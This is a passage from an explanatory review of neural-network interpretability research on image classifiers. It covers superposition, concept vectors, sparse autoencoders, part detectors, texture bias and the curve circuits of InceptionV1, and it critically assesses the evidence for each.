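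One unit can also represent several concepts. Unit 66 in AlexNet's fifth layer outlines sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi think it responds to the torso of a grazing animal, a single theme that has no label in Broden.

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated inputs. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues warned that networks often contain such units and called them a major challenge. The usual example, described in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, is a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already reported a unit in AlexNet's first fully connected layer for which images synthesised to activate it often blended a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of the starting image.

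If a unit responds to both cats and cars, it's hard to be certain that it is polysemantic, because the two might share some property that nobody has noticed. But mixed units make ablation results hard to interpret. Removing this unit could harm the recognition of both cats and cars, and the loss in accuracy on cars wouldn't mean that the network uses cats to recognise them.

### Three features in two dimensions

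A layer can have mixed units because its features lie at an angle to the unit axes, as in the rotated AlexNet. Another rotation would then separate the features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer stores more features than it has units, so no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. The model, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also uses, squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

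$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

In an example with three features, two units and $b = 0$, the columns of $W$ are feature directions 120 degrees apart: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. If only the first feature is present, $x = (1, 0, 0)$ and $h = (1, 0)$. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{T}$ measures how far it points along each direction, which gives $(1, -0.5, -0.5)$. The two negative numbers are interference from the overlap between directions. The ReLU sets them to zero, so the output is $(1, 0, 0)$, the same as $x$. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls $W^{T}W$ the interference matrix. Here it has 1 along the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

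The trick fails when features occur together. If the first two are present, the output is $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so each has half its original strength. If all three are present, they cancel and the output is zero.

Whether the triangle arrangement is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.004. Giving two features a unit each and dropping the third results in an error of 0.05. If each feature is present half of the time, the triangle's error is 0.56, compared with 0.50 for dropping a feature.

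The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained made a similar switch. With two dimensions for five features of different importance, a network stored only the two most important features when all five were frequently present. It stored four when each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. Large layers have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

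Elhage and colleagues' work shows that superposition can happen and explains why training might produce it, but they say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Direction alone is also an incomplete description of a layer's activations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that scaling the activations up or down can switch units in later layers on or off, even though the direction hasn't changed.

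### Directions for concepts that people choose

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to find the direction for a chosen concept and test whether a class depends on it. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a researcher does the following:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record the activations that both produce in one layer.
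2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, $v$, is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.
3. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra logit $h$ rises as the layer's activations $f(x)$ move along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

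Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient of the zebra logit is $(2, -1)$, and $v$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Then $S = 1.6 - 0.6 = 1$, so moving the activations towards "striped" raises the logit.

The classifier produces a vector even when both sets of pictures are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from 0.5. This check removed a result in which dots appeared to matter for zebras. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) presents adversarial attacks on concept-based tools. It compares the sensitivities for the concept directly with those for random images, using their size as well as their sign.

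Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people also looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and judged whether the image or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

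Cars are harder than captions to separate from the rest of a picture, because photographs of cars usually also show roads. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how far this misleads linear classifiers, or probes. They trained a probe for each of 148 kinds of object on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't. For each object they then found 50 pictures without the object that the probe wrongly accepted, and trained a second probe to recognise those. The second probes detected the object in new pictures with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, even though they had never seen it in training. The first probes averaged 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

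The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object. Images synthesised for the "car" vector contained road and vegetation, and the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky.

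But part of the similarity between the two vectors comes from the choice of pictures. The second probe learned from pictures that already scored high along the first vector, so its vector would tend to point the same way even if the first were mostly right. Some of the misclassified pictures may also contain things that resemble the object. The experiment shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned the intended concept, but it doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the background.

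The vectors still had some use. Moving along the "dog" vector raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for most other classes. But in several late layers, dog breeds didn't stand out from other classes. Kim's check with random pictures can't detect this kind of problem, because a vector for roads would also give consistent scores for cars. Probes trained on object outlines, or with the same weights at every position in the image, generally matched the concept better.

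### Directions found without labels

A concept vector can reveal only a concept that somebody thought to test. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any concepts. It encodes a layer's activations $a$ as a list of numbers $z$, then rebuilds them from the directions in its dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

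Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of it in the mixture. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|,$$

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises the use of many directions. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter descriptions but worse copies. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$.

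The triangle of three features shows why the penalty is necessary. The activation $(1, 0)$ equals one unit of the first direction, but also two units of the first plus one of each of the others, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Both descriptions are exact, but their penalties are $\lambda$ and $4\lambda$, so training favours the one that matches the feature actually present.

Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, and most early studies of image models looked only at late layers and showed few examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies TopK autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers and draws on about 6,600 hand-labelled features. Early features respond to colours, lines and corners, and later ones to more complex patterns, such as the foreheads of various animals. The second layer of one network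 has curve detectors for different angles, similar to those in convolutional networks.

The team mixed the features with raw neurons and rated how interpretable each one was, without knowing which was which. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the features as more interpretable than the neurons in every layer, although features in the middle layers were harder to understand. The team also kept only the most influential features and measured how much of the network's preference for a class remained. For one network, the average across selections of different sizes was 94.1 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for random selections of features and 61.4 per cent for the best selections of neurons.

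Raw neurons may be a weak baseline here. The autoencoders worked on the transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues give this stream as an example of a representation without special axes, so its individual coordinates have no particular reason to be meaningful. An autoencoder trained on a network with random weights would be a more demanding baseline, and researchers have used one for language models.

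Editing the network tests whether features affect its classifications. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty on the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into a few classes, such as churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. He then weakened the final weights in proportion to how much each unit contributed to a chosen feature. Suppressing the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches almost to zero and left the other classes nearly unchanged. A feature for towers responded to both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps, but suppressing it made the network worse only at recognising petrol pumps, perhaps because churches have other distinctive features such as steeples and stained glass.

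These edits show that the features affect the output, but other methods could also switch off a class. ROME, which edits weights using a single example and no autoencoder, did so about as cleanly. The network's last layer already has a set of weights for each class, so finding a direction for "church" just before it is a weak test. The tower feature is more interesting, because no class label corresponds to it and its effect on petrol pumps would have been hard to guess from the labels.

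## Object parts, prototypes and texture

On a common account of image recognition, a network's middle layers detect parts such as wheels and windows, and later layers combine them to recognize a car. If this is right, many units should respond to parts, and the network's answer should depend on how the parts are arranged. The early evidence that many units respond to parts came mostly from looking at a few images.

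In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) investigated this question using PASCAL-Part, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the parts of objects. They merged near-duplicate parts and dropped tiny or rare ones, which left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. They tested an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to detect objects.

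### Turning units into part detectors

They treated every local peak in a unit's activation map as a detection. A fifth-layer unit has a receptive field that covers most of an object, so its raw detections are far too large for an ear or a hoof. For each pair of unit and part, they therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts a box of the right size from the peak's position and the 3 × 3 activations around it. They counted a box as correct if its intersection over union with the real part was at least 0.4.

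Each detector's score was its average precision, which is high only if the detector finds most examples of the part with few false alarms. The best single unit for each part averaged 6.1 per cent without the fitted boxes and 19.0 per cent with them.

A part may look different from different angles, so they also searched for groups of units. A genetic algorithm started with 200 random groups, kept and recombined those that scored well, and repeated this for 100 rounds. The average rose to 24.2 per cent. Taking the same number of individually best units gave 18.8 per cent, because these often responded to the same view of the part.

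The team also made the test easier for the network by cropping each photograph to the object and using photographs from the network's own training set. They counted a part as present in the network if its best group reached 30 per cent, which they call a generous threshold. Only 34 of the 105 parts did. Cat heads (59.1 per cent) and horse torsos (72.3 per cent) passed easily, while horse ears (6.6 per cent) and people's feet (2.6 per cent) were far below. When the team ignored false alarms and asked only whether a group found more than half of the examples, 71 parts passed. As with the monarch butterfly unit, many of these groups respond to the right thing but also to many other things.

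Even a count of 34 may be too high. Units in AlexNet's first layer cover patches of only 11 × 11 pixels and respond to edges and colours, yet with fitted boxes the best of them scored 49 per cent on horse torsos and 73 per cent on bottle bodies. A torso fills the middle of a cropped image of a horse, so a formula that always guesses a large central box will often be right. Heads are better evidence, since the best single unit for people's heads scored 6.6 per cent in the first layer and 58.2 per cent in the fifth.

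### Why the early figures looked general

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as door handles, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two annotators to judge the 256 units of the fifth layer. For each unit and each kind of object, an annotator saw the ten photographs of the object which most activated the unit. The unit counted as having a theme if the highlighted regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten photographs.

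The team then measured each unit's importance by setting it to zero and recording how far the score for the object's class fell. On average, about nine units per class stood out. The average class score was 69.2; removing those nine units lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 lowered it by 28.8. The table shows what the annotators saw, in per cent; they were unsure about the remainder.

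| What the unit responds to | All 256 units | The nine most influential |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the object | 7 | 40 |
| Background, such as grass | 3 | 4 |
| Something else, such as a colour or half a wheel | 10 | 30 |
| Nothing consistent | 78 | 18 |

A researcher who picks the units that matter most for a class will see parts nearly six times as often as one who picks units at random. Looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly also makes parts seem more common. By the annotators' standard, 59 of the PASCAL-Part parts were present, compared with 34 by average precision, largely because a unit's ten strongest images include few of its false positives. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that this is how earlier work came to give such a strong impression of parts. That is a guess about how other researchers chose their figures, but both effects would have made parts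 look more common, and published examples can all be genuine and still misrepresent the layer.

The 40 per cent is also good news for interpretability, since it means that the units a network relies on most are unusually easy to name. The paper goes further and argues that networks learn the parts they need. To test this, the team blacked out each part in the photographs and measured how far the class score fell. The fall correlated at 0.65 with how well the network's units detected the part. But large parts are both more important to the score (a correlation of 0.87) and easier to detect (0.70). If these relationships are roughly linear, the correlation that remains between parts of equal size is

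$$\frac{0.65 - 0.87 \times 0.70}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.87^2)(1 - 0.70^2)}} \approx 0.1,$$

so size alone could explain nearly all of it.

### Parts found in groups of units

Marcel Simon, who had earlier matched single channels to the body parts of birds, next tried to find parts without any human marks. Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used the fact that parts of the same animal keep a fairly steady layout. A channel that follows the beak should stay at a similar offset from one that follows the wing, while a channel that responds to leaves should wander. For one view of the bird, they chose the ten channels that gave the smallest value of

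$$\sum_i \sum_p \|\mu_{i,p} - a_i - d_p\|^2,$$

where $\mu_{i,p}$ is the point in photograph $i$ with the largest gradient for channel $p$, $a_i$ is the bird's estimated centre and $d_p$ is the channel's usual offset from it. They then cropped close-ups around the chosen points and gave them, along with the whole photograph, to a classifier for 200 species.

With AlexNet, accuracy was 52.2 per cent without parts, 60.3 per cent with close-ups located using randomly chosen channels, and 68.5 per cent with parts. With the stronger VGG-19, the figures were 71.9, 79.4 and 81.0 per cent, so random channels gave most of the improvement. A close-up of almost any spot that activates the network seems to help, so higher accuracy is weak evidence that the channels detect parts. Simon and Rodner also list as a limitation of their method the assumption that each channel corresponds to one part.

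Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, dropped that assumption. They listed the activations of all the channels at one position in a VGG-16 layer, scaled the list to length one, and clustered similar lists from many positions and photographs. Scaling makes $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ the same pattern, so each cluster corresponds to a direction in the layer. To use a cluster as a part detector, they measured how close a new patch's scaled activations were to the cluster's centre.

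On seven marked points of cars, such as wheels and headlights, the best single units had a mean average precision of 0.38 and the best clusters 0.45. A classifier trained on the labels reached 0.58. On 35 car parts that the team annotated itself, the gap between units and clusters was wider, at 0.36 and 0.53. Some of those parts are combinations such as "front bumper and ground", defined by how a patch looks, which probably suits clustering. The clusters also had an advantage because the team built them only from pictures of cars, while the network's units are shared across 1,000 classes.

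The direction of the result is still believable, and it agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's later work on combinations of units. However, grouping units doesn't remove the problem of mixed meanings. Many clusters responded to two or three parts, usually ones that look alike, such as a car's side and front windows, and some responded to sky or railway track.

### Networks that classify by stored patches

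Other researchers tried to build parts into the network instead of searching for them afterwards. In ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, every class has a few prototypes. A prototype $p$ is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations $z$ at one position of the last convolutional layers. The network compares it with every position in a new photograph and keeps the best match:

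$$\max_z \; \log\frac{\|z - p\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p\|^2 + \varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, an exact match scores 9.2 and a patch at distance 1 scores 0.7. A final layer adds up the weighted scores for each class. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of its class, so the network's answer comes with pairs of pictures, each showing a patch of the bird being classified and a patch of a known bird that the network treats as similar.

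The sum is exactly what the network computes, whereas a saliency map is not guaranteed to match the network's computation. It is less clear whether the pictures explain the sum. Brendel and Bethge noted in a footnote to *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019) that two images with similar activations need not share anything a person would recognise. Two bird heads may match because of their shape, their colour or something people can't see.

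Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the worry in 2021 by showing that small, deliberate changes to a photograph could make a prototype match a patch that looks nothing like it. Ordinary JPEG compression, which people hardly notice, could also distort the similarities. The compression result is more damaging because most image networks are vulnerable to deliberate changes, whereas compression can distort a match without an attacker. A user who sees two heads side by side has no way to tell that this has happened.

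The 2022 HIVE study tested whether visual explanations help people, using nearly 1,000 participants and four methods, including ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM. Explanations made people more likely to trust the network even when it was wrong, and people still couldn't reliably tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Both prototypes and heat maps had this weakness, even though prototypes are part of the network's computation.

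One possible fix is to train the network to group patches more as people do. PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues presented in 2023, rewards the network for assigning the same prototype to two altered copies of a patch. This should make prototypes less sensitive to the alterations its developers chose, but it can't guarantee that patches sharing a prototype are similar in the way a viewer would expect.

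### Recognition from small patches

A network could detect every part of a bicycle without using the positions of the parts. Brendel and Bethge built networks, called BagNets, that cannot use them. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 × 3 filters have been replaced with 1 × 1 filters, so each unit's output depends only on a small square of the image. The network scores each square for every class and averages the scores, so five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle would.

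BagNets, which score small squares of an image separately and average the results, did surprisingly well on ImageNet. With squares 17 pixels wide, the correct class was among the top five answers 80.5 per cent of the time, about the same as AlexNet. With squares 33 pixels wide, the figure was 87.6 per cent, compared with about 93 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Because the final score is an average, readers can see exactly how much each square contributed. Some of the strongest evidence for "tench", a large fish, came from fingers, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera.

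BagNets, which classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches, show that such patches carry enough information to name most ImageNet photographs. Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks use patches in the same way. When they scrambled photographs with a program that keeps local patterns but destroys the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also masked several patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then together. The separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect in a BagNet, and they nearly did in VGG-16 when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart.

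Deeper networks behaved less like BagNets. Masking the 100 small patches that a 17-pixel BagNet ranked highest left the leading class with an average probability of 0.15 in VGG-16 but 0.37 in ResNet-152. The scrambling program doesn't work for ResNets, so the scrambling result, the most striking one, applies only to VGG-16.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, put shape and texture in conflict. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. From 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, they made 1,280 images, of which 1,200 combined the shape of one category with the texture of another. Ten people and four networks then chose a category for each image.

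The team counted only answers that matched either the shape or the texture and reported the share that matched the shape:

| | Shape answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 |

The team next repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape rather than texture 81 per cent of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training data and not from the network's design. BagNets using 9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 10.0 per cent on the repainted photographs, compared with 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet.

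The percentages in the table depend heavily on the scoring method. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network with 8 per cent correct shape answers and 2 per cent correct texture answers gets the same score as one with 80 and 20. They also let networks choose from all their classes instead of the 16 categories. Convolutional networks then named the shape on 4 per cent of the images and the texture on 21 per cent, compared with 20 and 30 per cent when limited to the 16 categories. For the same networks and images, those averages imply a shape share of 16 per cent with all classes and 40 per cent with the 16 categories.

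The human figure is also questionable, since people may have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images, their agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Geirhos and colleagues ran their own control, in which they filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. The networks were still biased towards texture, but less strongly. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes a criticism of the original images that would fit this result. It says that style transfer also spreads texture over the background, so the texture covers more of the image than the shape does.

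### Removing one kind of information at a time

Burgert and colleagues have two further objections. The "textures" often contain shapes (the picture for bottles, for example, shows many bottles side by side), and people in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes. More fundamentally, a network's preference when shape and texture conflict doesn't show what it needs when they agree, as they do in normal photographs.

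So they removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty people did the same task, answering with written labels. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

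| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The second conclusion is well supported, because the two ResNet-50s differ only in how they were trained. The first rests on a comparison between treatments of very different strength. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on shape and texture could therefore still lose more accuracy from the shuffle.

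Shuffling also creates false edges between the tiles. As a control, the team drew those seams over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy to 54 per cent of its normal level, and the full shuffle reduced it to 7 per cent. Roughly half of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the seams, although they also hide a little of the real shape.

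The shuffle also can't separate local shape from small patches in general. A 6 × 6 grid leaves tiles about 37 pixels wide, and only about 2 per cent of all 33-pixel squares in a photograph fit inside a single tile. Shuffling would therefore disrupt most of what a BagNet looks at, even though a BagNet uses no arrangement beyond its own small squares. Much of the dispute is about names. Burgert calls an eye or the rim of a wheel "local shape", Brendel and Bethge call it a "local feature", and Geirhos calls a wall of bottles a "texture". All three sets of results are consistent with older convolutional networks relying on small-scale detail far more than people do. The claim that these networks ignore shape is too strong. So is the claim that texture hardly matters to them, since a ResNet-50 tested on all 1,000 ImageNet classes lost 38 per cent of its accuracy when texture was reduced.

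None of these experiments isolates the arrangement of parts. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same tiles, so a network can distinguish them only by the tiles' order. A network scores a point if it names both pictures correctly. Guessing among the nine categories would score a point about 1 per cent of the time.

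BagNets scored near chance, as expected. Scores across 86 networks ranged from almost nothing to nearly human, and ImageNet accuracy predicted them poorly. Two vision transformers of the same size had ImageNet accuracies of 76 and 75 per cent but scored 24 and 78 per cent on the anagrams. The higher-scoring one had been trained on pictures paired with text. Training on repainted photographs made convolutional networks choose shape over texture much more often, but hardly improved their anagram scores. The painted animals look unlike ordinary photographs, which may have lowered some scores for reasons unrelated to shape. But if networks trained this way had learned to assemble parts into whole shapes, Doshi and colleagues should have seen a clear improvement. InceptionV1's car detector, whose weights favour windows above wheels, is evidence that a network can learn something about how parts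 are arranged, but the anagram results suggest that many networks name objects without using much of that information.

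## Circuits in the InceptionV1 network

The car detector comes from *Zoom In*, the 2020 article in which Olah and colleagues made three speculative claims: features are the basic parts of a network, weights connect them into readable circuits, and both recur in different networks. They most closely studied a family of ten units that respond to curves.

### Ten units for curves

The ten curve detectors are in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to a different orientation of curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) makes four claims about these units: that they are activated by curves themselves, rather than by something that accompanies curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no important second function; and that together they cover every orientation.

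Images synthesised with the 2017 method all showed a curve, even with the diversity term, which rewards differences between the images. If the unit had responded about equally to two unrelated things, the images would probably have shown both. But synthesised images show only the most extreme responses, so the team also looked at photographs.

They focused on unit 379, which was active in 11 per cent of cases, and sampled images from every level of activation, including the negative values that the ReLU later removes. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the unit's orientation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative values from curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

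Cammarata then sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. His labels matched strong activations well, but many images he hadn't labelled as curves still activated the unit. The team synthesised pictures from the unit's inputs for these images, found faint curves in many of them, and suggested that the unit was better at spotting curves than he was. That conclusion seems premature, because the inputs are largely earlier line and curve detectors, so a picture built from them may well contain curves even when the original image has none. A second person searching the same images for faint curves would have been a better check.

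Weak responses also far outnumber strong ones, so the team weighted each response by its strength. If 100 image patches each give an activation of 10 and five each give 400, the totals are 1,000 and 2,000, so the five strong responses count for more. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of unit 379's activation. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They did not publish a precision-recall curve, because labelling errors would have dominated the recall. The photographs alone therefore don't show that unit 379 meets the standard Gale and colleagues proposed for a detector.

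In more controlled tests, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. Its response gradually faded as the unit for the next orientation began to respond. They also drew curves, varying the radius and orientation separately. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour made little difference. To check whether any edge with the right slope would activate a unit as strongly, they drew angles and rounded the corners step by step. The response grew stronger as the corners became rounder.

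The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in a curve could move the activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond partially to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations.

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, each connected to each of the ten units by a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive weights in the grid trace the curve when the two connected units respond most strongly to similar orientations, and the weights along the curve are negative when the orientations are opposite.

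A simplified curve detector has three positions along an arc, with a weight of 1 for early detectors of the matching orientation and −1 for those of the opposite one. If a complete matching curve produces an early activation of 2 at each position, the total is 6. A fragment at one position gives 2. A curve bending the opposite way gives −6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The other curve units use the same pattern of weights, rotated, so someone who understands one unit largely understands the family. Units in the next layer combine curve detectors into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

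This reading simplifies the network a little. The real connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer, and the team multiplied the weights on either side of it together, ignoring the ReLU in between. They also don't understand the role of many small weights.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021, *Curve Circuits*) built a network with about 50,000 hand-written weights to test whether the parts they understood were enough to detect curves. It combines edges into lines, then lines and small curves into larger curves. Its units respond much like the learned ones to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, but it handles changes in colour and texture less well. The researchers therefore had a better understanding of how InceptionV1 detects curves than of how it ignores colour and texture.

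Each of these tests can mislead in a different way. Many of the photographs that activate unit 379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might call it a clock detector, which the drawn arcs rule out. Drawings cover only the shapes that somebody thought to draw, but the photographs include many others. The hand-written weights show that an algorithm could produce the responses, and the learned weights show that the network contains something very similar.

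A wrong explanation with a one in five chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four once in 625 times. The actual tests are not fully independent, since one team designed them all and several rely on synthesised images. Their agreement is still much stronger evidence than any single result, and no other units in this literature have comparable support.

### A car detector

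The car unit is three layers later, in mixed4c. Its main inputs include units for windows, car bodies and wheels. It favours windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. If this reading is right, turning photographs of cars upside down should weaken its response.

Olah and colleagues support their account of this circuit with synthesised images and the network's weights, which is much less evidence than they had for curves. The same is true of their four-layer circuit for dog heads. It has separate paths for heads facing left and right, each of which suppresses the other, and later units respond to both directions. This structure surprised the researchers, because a network could instead recognise dogs from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. They planned to test their account by editing the weights.

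In the layer after the car unit, the network spreads information about cars over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues see this as superposition. They argue that the mixing can't be a failure to tell cars from dogs, because the network had already separated them. The argument is reasonable but doesn't establish why training produced the mixture. Mixed units also make circuits much harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

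### Curves that no single unit detects

The ten curve units leave two ranges of orientation uncovered. "Double curve" units, which respond to curves in two quite different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) investigated these gaps with sparse autoencoders, which search for directions instead of single units. She trained them on the network's first five layers and tested the resulting curve features with the same kind of drawings Cammarata's team had used. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

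One double curve unit split mainly into three features: a curve in each of the two orientations and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the remaining double curve was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on using many features. As the penalty rose, the double curve's maximum activation fell and the two single curves' maximum activations rose. Other units also became easier to describe. One that Olah's team could not classify split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complicated edge patterns.

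Gorton calls this a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, the new curve features passed a test designed for something else, which is better evidence than an attractive set of the images that activate them most.

The claim about features holds up well in a modest form, which is that the early layers contain directions that people can describe and whose responses they can predict. Gorton's results favour treating features as directions rather than single units, a possibility *Zoom In* allowed for. It is much less clear that features are the "fundamental unit" of the network. The double curve faded when Gorton changed a training setting, and nothing in the network determines which setting gives the true list of features.

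### Deeper layers and automatic searches

Olah's team sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers into rough families, though it examined many of them for only a few minutes. Those layers hold about 18 per cent of the network's roughly 5,800 channels. Researchers studied far fewer units in detail. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five deeper layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. Each layer runs filters of different sizes side by side, in branches, and he examined whether the branches specialise. In most of these layers, the features he found in the 5 × 5 branch responded to animals. He also traced a circuit by removing the activations most closely related to a feature and finding what changed most in the next layer. Features for animals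 facing left and right led to one for animal faces, which led to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs.

Bozoukov gives examples rather than a full survey, and his measure of specialisation needs a baseline. About 40 per cent of the animal-face feature's norm lies in the 5 × 5 branch, which supplies 64 of that layer's 512 channels. If "norm" means the ordinary length of a vector, a random direction would have about $\sqrt{64/512}$, or 35 per cent, of its length there, so 40 per cent is close to chance. If it means squared length, the random figure is 12.5 per cent, and the feature has about three times that share in the branch. Bozoukov also cites a 2024 blog post in which Gorton found interpretable features in mixed5b, the last of these layers, and a circuit leading into it. People have therefore extended the work to deeper layers, but without the range of tests used for curves.

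In an early online discussion of the article by Olah and colleagues, a reader asked how much performance a network would lose if someone rebuilt it using only the parts they understood. Researchers understand far too little of InceptionV1 to run that test. Automatic searches measure something related, namely how much of a network is needed to produce each answer.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a search that scores AlexNet's connections by their contribution to one class and removes the lowest-scoring ones. A median of 5 per cent of the connections reached 85 per cent of the full network's score. Andrade (2025) extracted one circuit for each class and adjusted a single number in each to correct its overall activation. The circuits averaged 47.5 per cent accuracy on 30 new photographs per class, compared with 52.3 per cent for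 the intact network.

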